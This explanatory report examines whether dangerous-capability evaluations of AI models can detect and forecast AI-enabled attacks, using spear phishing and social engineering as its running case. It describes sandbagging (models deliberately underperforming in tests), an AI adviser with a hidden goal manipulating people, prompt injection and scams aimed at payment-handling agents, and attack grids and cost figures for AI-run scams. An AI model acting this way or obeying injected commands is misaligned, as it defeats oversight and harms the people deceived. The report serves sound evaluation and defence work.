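# Can dangerous-capability evaluations detect and forecast AI-enabled attacks?

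## What dangerous-capability evaluations do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests before releasing a new model, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The tests are necessary because training gives a language model abilities that its developers did not build in individually. They discover these abilities only by trying the model out, and they miss some.

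Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results of these evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks with "if-then commitments" that tie test results to precautions. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security and monitoring if a model proves able to help novices make a biological weapon. Most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act on their own. Some developers added harmful manipulation in 2025.

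Evaluators usually start from an attack type, a recognisable way of causing harm. Social engineering is a family of attack types in which the attacker deceives or pressures people into giving access, information, money or approval. Voice phishing uses fraudulent phone calls. Spear phishing uses fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, sometimes with a copy of a website that the recipient uses at work. Tailoring can make the attack more effective than generic phishing, but as *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it also takes more time and money. This makes tailoring a bottleneck, a slow and expensive stage of the attack, and a model that reads quickly and writes well might remove it. Spear phishing is therefore a good case to follow through an evaluation. The attack is old and familiar, but its success depends on how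 a person reacts, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### One evaluation, step by step

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the evaluation procedure in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For an existing model, evaluators identify how it could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, try to get the model to do those tasks, and, if it can, take some action such as withholding release. For models not yet built, evaluators also choose a precursor capability, a lesser ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and test current models for it.

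An evaluator worried about spear phishing first writes a threat model, which describes who attacks whom, how, and what AI adds. In one threat model, a small criminal group might seek the passwords of a company's staff, using an AI model to do the research and writing for thousands of targets. In another, an attacker might send a single, expert message to a chief executive. The choice determines what the later steps should measure, because the cost of each message matters a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

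A precursor to the mass campaign might be the ability to write one convincing email to a person described in the prompt. An evaluator would expect a model to show this ability before it could keep up a deception over a long exchange, and would hope to have enough time in between to prepare.

The next step is to design a proxy task, a safe and scorable stand-in for the real attack. Because evaluators cannot defraud real people, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 models on simulated victims. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still a clear example. One language model invents a victim with an occupation, interests, a home region and a cultural background, and another plays that victim. The model under test talks to the victim, builds rapport and tries to bring about a security lapse, such as installing malware or leaking company secrets.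 A judge model scored 250 test cases for each model. Four people also rated ten of the cases on a five-point scale from very poor to excellent, without knowing which model had produced which text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 and the largest Llama 3 model 2.62. The judge's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.89), although four raters and ten cases make this a weak check.

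The evaluator also has to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lack the safety training that leads a model to refuse requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Refusal tests are separate and measure a model's safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the company's newer model a score of 100 for refusing social-engineering requests, but that score doesn't show how well the model could deceive people without its safeguards.

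Developers then have to decide how much capability is too much. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level so that a model does not pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not quantify that phrase, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Other developers' frameworks also typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

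The last step is to decide how to act on the results. Wan and colleagues judged Llama 3 against rival models rather than against a fixed threshold. They found it moderately persuasive and concluded that it was unlikely to add to the risk from systems already available. Under Google's current procedure, a model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer analysis. One that reaches a critical misuse level can go to outside users only after a governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Before Meta's recent release, its testers could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for the model without safeguards. Meta then applied refusal mechanisms and monitoring, rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model.

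### What a reassuring result assumes

A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much. Failure is harder to interpret, because several other conditions must hold before it supports the conclusion that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart's main contribution is a list of these conditions.

For an existing model, they name three conditions: the evaluators must have considered every relevant attack type, they must have adequately elicited the model's abilities, and the proxy task must be one that a model has to master to do the dangerous thing. If a model could cause the same harm another way, failing the proxy task is weak evidence that it can't cause the harm. For example, a model that is poor at building rapport over a long chat might still write a short, plausible request that needs no rapport. The proxy condition is one part of validity, the degree to which a test score reflects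 what would happen in a real attack.

For future models the list grows to seven. The worries about coverage, proxies and elicitation return, now applied to attack types and precursors that evaluators have to anticipate, and there are four new ones:

- The dangerous capability must really depend on the precursor, so that it cannot arrive first.
- The gap between the two must be wide enough, and testing frequent enough, for evaluators to catch the warning.
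- Evaluators must track everything that raises capability, including data quality and better algorithms as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts from all this must be accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models where the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then need only do better than the attackers and can have advantages that the public lacks, such as access to a model without safety training. They mostly do not see how anyone could justify the assumptions where the danger is an AI system acting on its own. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they also call it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important attack types or draw out too little of what a model can do.

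They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts check the justifications, and that development halt where these fall short. The list of assumptions follows from the logic of inferring safety from a failed test, but one can accept it without accepting the halt, which also depends on how one weighs the drawbacks of delay. There is wide agreement that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries helped to shape, contains the same warning.

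### The main kinds of test

Question sets require the fewest resources of any evaluation format. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be used to cause harm. Meta's model scored 91.1 on the cybersecurity part and three rivals scored between 90.1 and 91.0, so the set no longer distinguishes well between leading models.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These puzzles are easy to grade, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) notes that finding a flag does not closely resemble a realistic attack. Real attackers work through an attack chain, the sequence of stages from researching the target to causing the final harm. Evaluators therefore also use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to link many steps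 together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover the earlier stage in which an attacker might phish an employee.

Tests with simulated victims, as in the Llama 3 evaluation, are fast, cheap and repeatable, but a language model may not react as a person would. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports success rates of 24% for the version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 14% for the version with 405 billion. The 70-billion version also played the victim and acted as judge, so it filled all three roles in its own trials. Neither figure is an estimate of how many employees would fall for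 the message.

Human-subject experiments put real people in the target's place under controlled conditions. According to a Google DeepMind representative in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company's new tests for manipulation include such experiments.

Uplift trials instead put people in the attacker's place to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial that compared novices who had access to several leading models with similar novices who had only ordinary internet search, as both groups attempted biosecurity tasks. Wan and colleagues ran a hacking trial with both novices and experts and found no statistically significant uplift from Llama 3 over a search engine. Success rates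 varied so much from person to person that the trial could have detected only a large effect. Most uplift trials also use proxy tasks for ethical reasons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring how similar each proxy is to the task of real concern, and extending a finding to less similar tasks only after the proxy has predicted results well on close ones.

### Four questions that people run together

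A headline about a dangerous model can lead readers to four conclusions, but a single test rarely supports more than one.

Most of the formats above address detection, which means determining whether the model being tested has a capability. Predicting whether a later model will have it is forecasting, which covers any estimate made beforehand, including when a capability will arrive or how often a behaviour will occur. Predicting whether attackers will use the capability is also forecasting, but it is about people's behaviour, which depends on their costs, the older methods they could use instead and the defences they must get past. The most direct evidence for this is threat intelligence, meaning evidence about real attackers from incidents and from misuse of AI services. Identification means naming an attack type that nobody has listed and judging it worth testing before any test exists.

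In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 32-step cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. This shows that evaluations can detect the ability to attack small, undefended networks. AISI added that its evidence does not establish when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these skills would work against defended real-world systems. Repeated runs also cannot reveal kinds of attack that the range leaves out.

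### The limiting step

The limiting step in evaluation is the one whose improvement would do most to improve the final answer. A small calculation with invented numbers makes the idea concrete. Suppose a useful warning requires three things: someone has identified the attack type, the test measures the capability validly, and someone translates the score correctly into a level of risk. Give these chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The chance of a useful warning is then

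0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

Now add 0.1 to one factor at a time:

| Factor improved | Calculation | Chance of a useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Valid measurement | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Translation into risk | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.18 |

Measurement is the weakest factor here, so work on it produces the largest gain. When factors are multiplied together, raising one increases the product by the size of the rise times all the other factors, and that multiplier is largest for the lowest factor.

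In real evaluations, the steps may not be independent. A more precise threat model tends to produce a better proxy task, so work on identification could also raise the value for measurement. An extra 0.1 also costs more at some steps than at others. If measurement were very expensive to improve and identification cheap, money might do more good spent on identification, even though measurement is weaker. Nobody has reliable values for any of the three factors, which is a large part of why informed people disagree about which step is the limiting one.

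Views differ on the main weakness of dangerous-capability evaluations. One view is that evaluators can test only for attacks that somebody has already thought of. Another is that the important attack types are mostly known, but the tests poorly measure what a model can do with those attack types. A third is that even an accurate measure of capability omits the costs, incentives and defences that determine whether attacks happen.

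## The view that identifying attack types is the limiting step

Evaluators cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined, but identification is the limiting step only if, once an attack type is identified, they can measure and forecast it well enough to be useful. If they can't, identifying more types would only give them more attacks to test badly.

The argument for the first claim is that a missing test is worse than a bad one, because a bad test at least produces a score. Other people can question that score, repeat the test with better prompts or write harder tasks. In the multiplication above, an unlisted attack has an identification factor of zero, so the chance of a useful warning is zero even if the other two factors are 1. A textbook from CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, calls this perhaps the most fundamental limit on evaluation, because developers may miss whole categories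 of risk that nobody has conceived of.

Once researchers have identified an attack type, they can build a test for it fairly quickly. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) turned one attack type, the deception of an AI agent that handles its user's payments and messages, into 320 test tasks. Each task has a script that sets the attacker's false identity, what the attacker knows about the user, and a series of requests that grow from small sums to large ones. Each script took about an hour to design, or roughly eight working weeks for the whole set, not counting the work of simulating more than 30 applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then played the attacker against 11 models. In the Chinese-language tasks, it obtained money or sensitive information in 16.9% of conversations with the most resistant model, GPT-6, and in 84.3% with the least resistant, the small Qwen3-8B.

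### Evaluators against attackers

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart's standard is that evaluators must do better than the attackers, which applies to finding attack types as well as exploiting them. This is demanding, but the list of attack types doesn't have to be complete, because evaluators can ignore any attack that no attacker could discover.

The evaluators' main advantage is early and privileged access to the model, which they can also train further on dangerous tasks. They lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match states, whose abilities are hard to use as a benchmark because they are secret. A state may not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts, but it would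 have reason to invest in one that made an attack much cheaper.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found long-standing weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods, which gives defenders time to switch to newer standards. Early access put the evaluators ahead of the public, though outsiders cannot know whether an intelligence agency had found the same weaknesses earlier. Both companies already test their models' cryptographic abilities, so the researchers found new weaknesses within a known attack type, which does not show that they could have identified an unknown one.

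Evaluators have less of a head start in social engineering. A text scam doesn't need the newest model, and criminals learn every day from real victims, which evaluators cannot ethically do. Malwarebytes' *How AI made scams more convincing in 2025* (2026) observes that most cybercriminals stick with what works, but that a new method spreads quickly once it proves effective. A list of past scams will therefore cover much of what comes next, but an evaluator who learns of a new method from its first victims may have little time to build a test for it.

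### Risks that nobody has listed

Barnett and Thiergart also argue that, even without a contest with human attackers, the people who write threat models can overlook threats. An AI system may also have abilities unlike those of any person, because it learned from different material. Their example is a language model also trained on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts miss. A list based on what human attackers do would omit such threats.

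Gaps in the list of attack types can also make it harder to get a model to show its full capabilities in testing. A model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Some researchers propose countering this by training the model on worked examples of the task. This may work for known software vulnerabilities, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that hasn't been discovered.

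These arguments show that important attack types could be missing, but they don't estimate how many or how much harm they would do. A lack of human examples to train on also does not always keep an ability hidden, because in the cryptography findings, models helped researchers find weaknesses that people had missed. Abilities are hardest to detect when a model conceals them.

Barnett and Thiergart agree with only part of the view. They doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast even a capability that evaluators have named, because a single improvement in training or elicitation could produce the dangerous capability and its precursor at the same time. They would therefore expect forecasting to remain a problem even if evaluators had a complete list of attack types.

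It is hard to find anyone who defends both halves of this view. CeSIA's textbook comes close to the first. A contributor to *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, an Alignment Forum discussion, comes close to the second, arguing that evaluations can support probabilistic forecasts of capability but not strict guarantees. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* calls for good threat models, tasks that measure well and a safety margin, without ranking threat models above the rest. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* makes listing the threats the first step in evaluation, but its purpose is to argue for better-made tests. The full view can be pieced together from these sources, but it should not be attributed to any of them.

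### Naming attacks and choosing among them

Social engineering is a good test of the view because researchers have already broken it into components. In the conference paper *Towards an Ontological Model Defining the Social Engineering Domain*, Mouton, Leenen and colleagues (2014) reviewed five earlier taxonomies and found that they tended to mix up different things, such as the medium of an attack and the technique. In their model, every attack has an attacker, a target, a medium, a goal, at least one technique and at least one "compliance principle", a reason the target complies, such as respect for authority. They hold that any principle, technique and goal can be combined with any form of communication, from a conversation to an infected flash drive left for someone to find.

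McArdle, Balduzzi and colleagues, in *The Future of Social Engineering*, written for the security company TrendAI, use a simpler version with three parts: a medium, a lie and an "ask". In other words, an attack combines a channel, a false story and a request. Published lists can supply the entries for each:

- **Channels.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) names the five most common ways in which scammers reached people who reported losing money in 2025: a website or app, social media, a phone call, email and text message.
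- **Stories.** The Federal Reserve's *Classify Whether an Incident is a Scam* has eight specific types, plus a catch-all. Four are about merchandise, an investment, property or a romance. In the others, the scammer poses as a government body, a bank, another business, or a relative or friend.
- **Requests.** McArdle and colleagues mention five: reveal a password, run a malicious file, invest, send money, or hand over personal data.

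This gives 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 combinations. For example, an email that claims to be from a bank and asks for a password is ordinary phishing, and a phone call from a supposed relative who needs money is the "grandson in trouble" scam. Some combinations are implausible, but a person can list all 200 in minutes.

The number of attack types depends heavily on how finely one divides attacks. *Social Engineering Attack Examples, Templates and Scenarios* (Mouton, Leenen and Venter, 2016) lists six compliance principles. An attack can use any non-empty set of them, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and 200 × 63 = 12,600. The same article groups documented attacks into ten templates, which researchers can fill in with new people and organisations to make test scenarios. A claim that an evaluation covers "most attack types" therefore means little unless the evaluator explains what counts as one type.

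Testing the combinations takes much more work than listing them. If each of the 200 needed a script for each of four difficulty levels in each of two languages, as in He and colleagues' benchmark, there would be 1,600 scripts to write. At an hour per script, that would take one full-time designer 40 weeks. AI models can write scripts too, and He and colleagues used one to generate tasks for training a defender. Tests on people are harder to speed up, especially when the deception itself takes weeks.

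So evaluators have to choose, and reasonable criteria point to different attacks. In the FTC's data on scams that began on social media, shopping scams were the most common, reported by more than 40% of the people who lost money. Investment scams caused the largest losses, $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion reported, followed by romance scams at $298 million. None of these figures measures what AI adds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends measuring which bottleneck a model removes and how that changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. By that standard, romance scams might come first, because so much of the work is conversation.

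A defender of the view can accept all this and still call identification the limiting step, because identification includes judging which attack types are worth testing. But this changes the claim. For attacks made of familiar parts, evaluators have too few good reasons to choose one candidate over another, and such reasons come largely from evidence about real attackers and their costs. Naming an attack type also doesn't commit evaluators to testing it, as OpenAI showed when it removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories.

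### Attacks outside the grid

A grid can generate only combinations of its entries. The FTC's five channels omit physical contact, which *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) includes in its list, so none of the 200 combinations covers an infected flash drive. Adding physical contact as a sixth channel fixes this and brings the total to 240. It is harder to tell whether AI creates attacks that need a new dimension.

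The best candidate for a new attack type is deceiving a person's AI assistant. Mouton and colleagues defined the target of social engineering as an individual or an organisation, which was reasonable in 2014, but an assistant that can make payments is neither. If evaluators add a choice of target, person or assistant, the original 200 combinations become 400. People who stress identification have this sort of gain from a single new idea in mind.

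However, McArdle and colleagues, describing the situation in 2024, had already suggested that attackers might socially engineer a digital assistant or use one assistant to deceive another. In November 2026, He and colleagues published what they describe as the first interactive test environment for such attacks. Researchers had identified this type of attack well before it was tested systematically, so the delay in this case was in building the test.

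One could also object that prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, is an old type of attack aimed at a new kind of victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* takes roughly this view, classing prompt injection as social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real-world versions increasingly resemble social engineering. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) similarly argues that web-browsing AI agents inherit the blind spots that social engineers exploit in people. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, however, calls OpenAI's comparison with scams on people misleading.

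He and colleagues' results help settle this because the team ran each task twice, once with ordinary deception and once with commands to the model added to the attacker's messages. The table gives the share of Chinese-language tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Deception alone | Deception with added commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
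| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

Deceiving an AI assistant is at least partly a different attack from scamming a person, because a model's resistance to ordinary lies poorly predicts its resistance to lies combined with commands. Safety instructions almost eliminated GPT-5.4's losses to plain deception, yet the combined attack still succeeded 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when the attacker added commands, perhaps because they made the attack more obvious. An evaluator who tested only scams used on people would have badly misjudged both models.

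### Old attacks made cheap

The other candidate is an AI system that sustains thousands of long, trusting relationships at once. The closest existing crime is the romance-baiting scam, in which criminals spend weeks or months winning a person's trust and then steer them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers, many of whom were victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted targets and built trust with them, mostly through text conversations that a language model could take over.

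The researchers then tested whether a model could do the job. For seven days, 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample was small, a week is shorter than a real scam, and the study tested how trust is built but not the theft itself. The results still support the claim that a model can do the most labour-intensive part of the scam.

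Yet the grid already includes this attack, as a combination of social media, a romance and a request to invest. Someone who doubts that AI creates many new attack types can argue that the grid also includes most other examples. In *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, O'Neill and Heiding (2025) estimate that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale. They also predict that AI will produce methods that people have not imagined, but their worked examples are familiar deceptions done faster or better, such as tailored emails and faked video interviews.

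A large enough fall in cost changes who becomes a victim. In an invented example, one spear-phishing target in 500 loses $1,000, so the attacker gains an average of $2 per target. At a cost of $5 per target, the campaign loses money and nobody runs it. If the cost falls by 99%, to 5 cents, the same messages with the same success rate make a profit of $1.95 per target. Romance-baiting gangs currently screen their targets for wealth and vulnerability because building trust takes so much labour. If a model does that work, they have less reason to exclude people who are poorer or less vulnerable.

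A test that scores how persuasive a model is in a single conversation would give the same result before and after such a fall in cost. To detect the change, an evaluator has to recognise beforehand that the danger lies in the number of conversations, and measure how many a model can sustain and at what price. Defences can have the same gap. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used content filters, the filters flagged none of them, probably because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

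## The view that measurement is the limiting step

Identifying a dangerous capability doesn't seem to be the hard part of evaluation, because tests can disagree widely even on a familiar attack. Security researchers have understood buffer overflows for decades. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting adjacent memory. In 2024, two teams tested the same model on the same set of overflow tasks, and its average score was 0.05 out of 1 in one team's test and 1.00 in the other's.

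People who think measurement is the limiting step regard such cases as typical and consider the scores too unreliable to support a release decision. Evaluators may draw out too little of what a model can do. They may test deception on simulated victims who don't behave like people. Or they may grade what the model writes instead of how much it helps an attacker.

### Weak elicitation

The lower score comes from CyberSecEval 2, an earlier edition of Meta's test suite. Meta's researchers showed each model the source code of a small program and required it to reply only with an input that would exploit the flaw. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that nearly worked. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and the researchers concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

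Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, considered this set-up unrealistically hard because human researchers find flaws by making a guess, testing it and trying again. Their framework, Project Naptime, gave models a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running scripts, allowed up to 16 reasoning steps, and checked each answer automatically. With this framework, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt at each task and 1.00 with ten. Repetition alone does not explain the rise, because 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt raised the score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, also raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

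Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In a second group of tasks, where the model had to make a program crash, Glazunov and Brand noticed that some programs had an unintended weakness that was easy to exploit. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Evaluators now routinely give models tools, but large gaps remain, and many of them come from limits on computing power. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model finished AISI's 32-step cyber range with a cap below 30 million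 tokens.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so the underestimate grows as models improve. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference compounds in a forecast. If low-budget tests show the feasible task length doubling every five months, it would rise eightfold over 15 months (three doublings). On a trend 60% steeper, it would rise 28-fold (4.8 doublings).

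One inexpensive remedy is to offer outsiders prizes for eliciting a model's capabilities, which gives evaluators an independent check on whether their own staff have missed something the model can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes two hacking competitions with open tracks for AI teams. The AI teams finished in the top 5% of a field of 400 teams and the top 10% of a field of 8,000, and the prizes totaled $7,500.

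These remedies are harder to apply to social engineering. AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A model writing to an imaginary victim gets no feedback comparable to running code. If its score levels off, the cause might be the lack of feedback rather than a lack of ability, and a criminal would get that feedback from real victims.

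### Simulated victims

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, tested AI scammers on simulated victims in English and Chinese. They paired each of eight models with every other and with itself. One model attempted one of ten types of fraud that China's Ministry of Public Security has described, and the other played an ordinary person. A conversation ended when the scam worked, the victim recognised it, something went wrong or ten turns had passed. Two trained annotators checked the outcomes. The scam worked in only 4.1% to 5.4% of the 18,648 dialogues, depending on the language.

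The low success rate does not show that models are poor scammers, because it depends on the victim as well as the attacker, and a wary enough victim makes any attacker look harmless. The victim in these dialogues was a model that had probably been trained on many warnings about fraud, and its instructions encouraged it to ask questions. It had no money to lose and was never tired, lonely or in a hurry.

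The attackers were handicapped too, because they had to use placeholders instead of realistic account details and links. Between 20% and 30% of the dialogues broke down, mostly because of a model's safety rules. The team left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to play the scammer at the first turn. Ten turns is also short compared with the seven days the model had to win people's trust in Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting experiment.

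Yuan and colleagues wanted to map the tactics that scammers and victims use against each other, and they warn against reading their rates as estimates of how well real scams work. When a model doesn't fall for a scam, evaluators learn how readily that model recognises scams under the instructions it was given. This is useful for judging an AI assistant that handles someone's payments, but it is weak evidence of whether that person would fall for the scam.

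A stricter definition of success solves only part of the problem. *From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the simulated victim then takes a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a fake site. Such a step is closer to the harm that matters than a promise made in conversation, but whether the simulated victim takes it still depends on a model's output.

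Few studies directly compare simulated targets with human ones. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) did so for four decisions: which candidate to hire, which business plan to present, which fund to invest in, and whether to let a coding assistant into one's private files. An AI adviser with a hidden goal tried to push 120 people towards the wrong choice, and it succeeded in 65.4% of the conversations without protective warnings. The researchers then ran the same scenarios and adviser with various language models as targets. Any single model predicted people's decisions badly because its choices varied too little between runs. Averaging over several models brought the results closer to the human ones, though many differences remained. Across a larger set of 14 scenarios, simulated targets gave in 34.7% of the time, but the scenarios and models differed, so the gap between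 the two rates does not measure the simulation's error.

Simulated people don't always err towards caution, either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on ordinary customer-service tasks and found the simulators too cooperative, which made the AI agents under test look better than they were. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on similar tasks. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, and they were least like real users when standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Neither study involved scams. Still, if the error changes direction with the task and the population, evaluators can't correct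 for it by multiplying every score by the same factor.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 as a persuader with a script that merely repeated, every turn, that a statement was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the target changed its belief more, on average, in response to the script than to GPT-5. In one example, about whether governments should be able to censor the internet, the target's belief rose from 0.027 to 0.030 in response to GPT-5's arguments and to 0.92 in response to repetition. An evaluator who used this target to compare persuaders would be measuring a quirk of the model playing it.

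Replacing simulated victims with human participants removes one source of error but can introduce another. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), researchers studying scam calls told participants that the conversation might be fraudulent, because using real scam calls would have been unethical. The warning made participants suspicious from the start.

### Grading outputs instead of uplift

Grading a phishing email written by a model shows how good the email is, but not how much the model would help an attacker. If the attacker could have written an equally good email, or copied one from an old campaign, the model has added nothing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that most current testing doesn't measure this difference. Red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful material, usually end once the material appears, before anyone checks whether a person could use it. When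 people take part in testing, they usually grade the model's output instead of using the model themselves.

The proposed alternative is an uplift trial with a third condition. Besides comparing people who have the model with a control group who have only ordinary tools, evaluators let the model attempt the task alone, which shows whether the people using it contributed anything or only passed on its answers. From the results, evaluators calculate two ratios:

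U (uplift) = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

S (synergy) = performance with the model ÷ the better of person alone and model alone

In a hypothetical example, participants playing scammers persuade 2% of their targets unaided and 6% with a model's help, while the model alone persuades 5%. This gives U = 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and S = 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. The model triples the participants' success rate, but it could achieve most of that gain without them.

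The finding can depend on which outcome is measured. Suppose the model leaves the success rate at 2% but lets each participant approach 50 times as many targets in an hour. The model looks harmless if success is measured per target, because U is 1, but U is 50 if success is measured per hour. The hourly figure matters for a mass campaign. A ratio also hides absolute size, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%. And if nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but it could easily be chance if the control group is small.

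Sample size is the main obstacle. Overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm, so the proposal asks for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for instance a fivefold uplift. When each participant either succeeds or fails, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. If p₁ is 2%, detecting a fivefold uplift takes about 220 people in each group, and detecting a doubling takes about 1,900. Graded scores need fewer people than a simple success or failure. Even so, past trials have been very small. One Anthropic trial on acquiring a virus had 24 participants, eight per condition. An OpenAI trial on biological threats had 100, with 25 per condition, and produced a U of 1.15 that was not statistically significant.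 A result like that cannot distinguish a harmless model from a moderately dangerous one.

Such trials also take months, and developers may release another model in the meantime. By contrast, Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations for about $1,050 in model fees. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a compromise in which evaluators use existing trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimate each new model's uplift from its scores, and run new trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. This could work once there are enough good trials. Until then, the estimates would have the same faults as the benchmarks.

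Social engineering studies are even more expensive, because participants who play the attacker need someone to deceive. The romance-baiting experiment came close to the full design, but it did not test human operators working with a model's help, which is how many criminals would probably start.

### AI judges and several languages

Large tests also need graders, and increasingly the grader is another model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) examined how well this works. Government bodies from five continents tested two AI agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language covering fraud and the leaking of sensitive information. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, while others hid a harmful instruction in material the agent would read during the task. Two judge models and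 human annotators then decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

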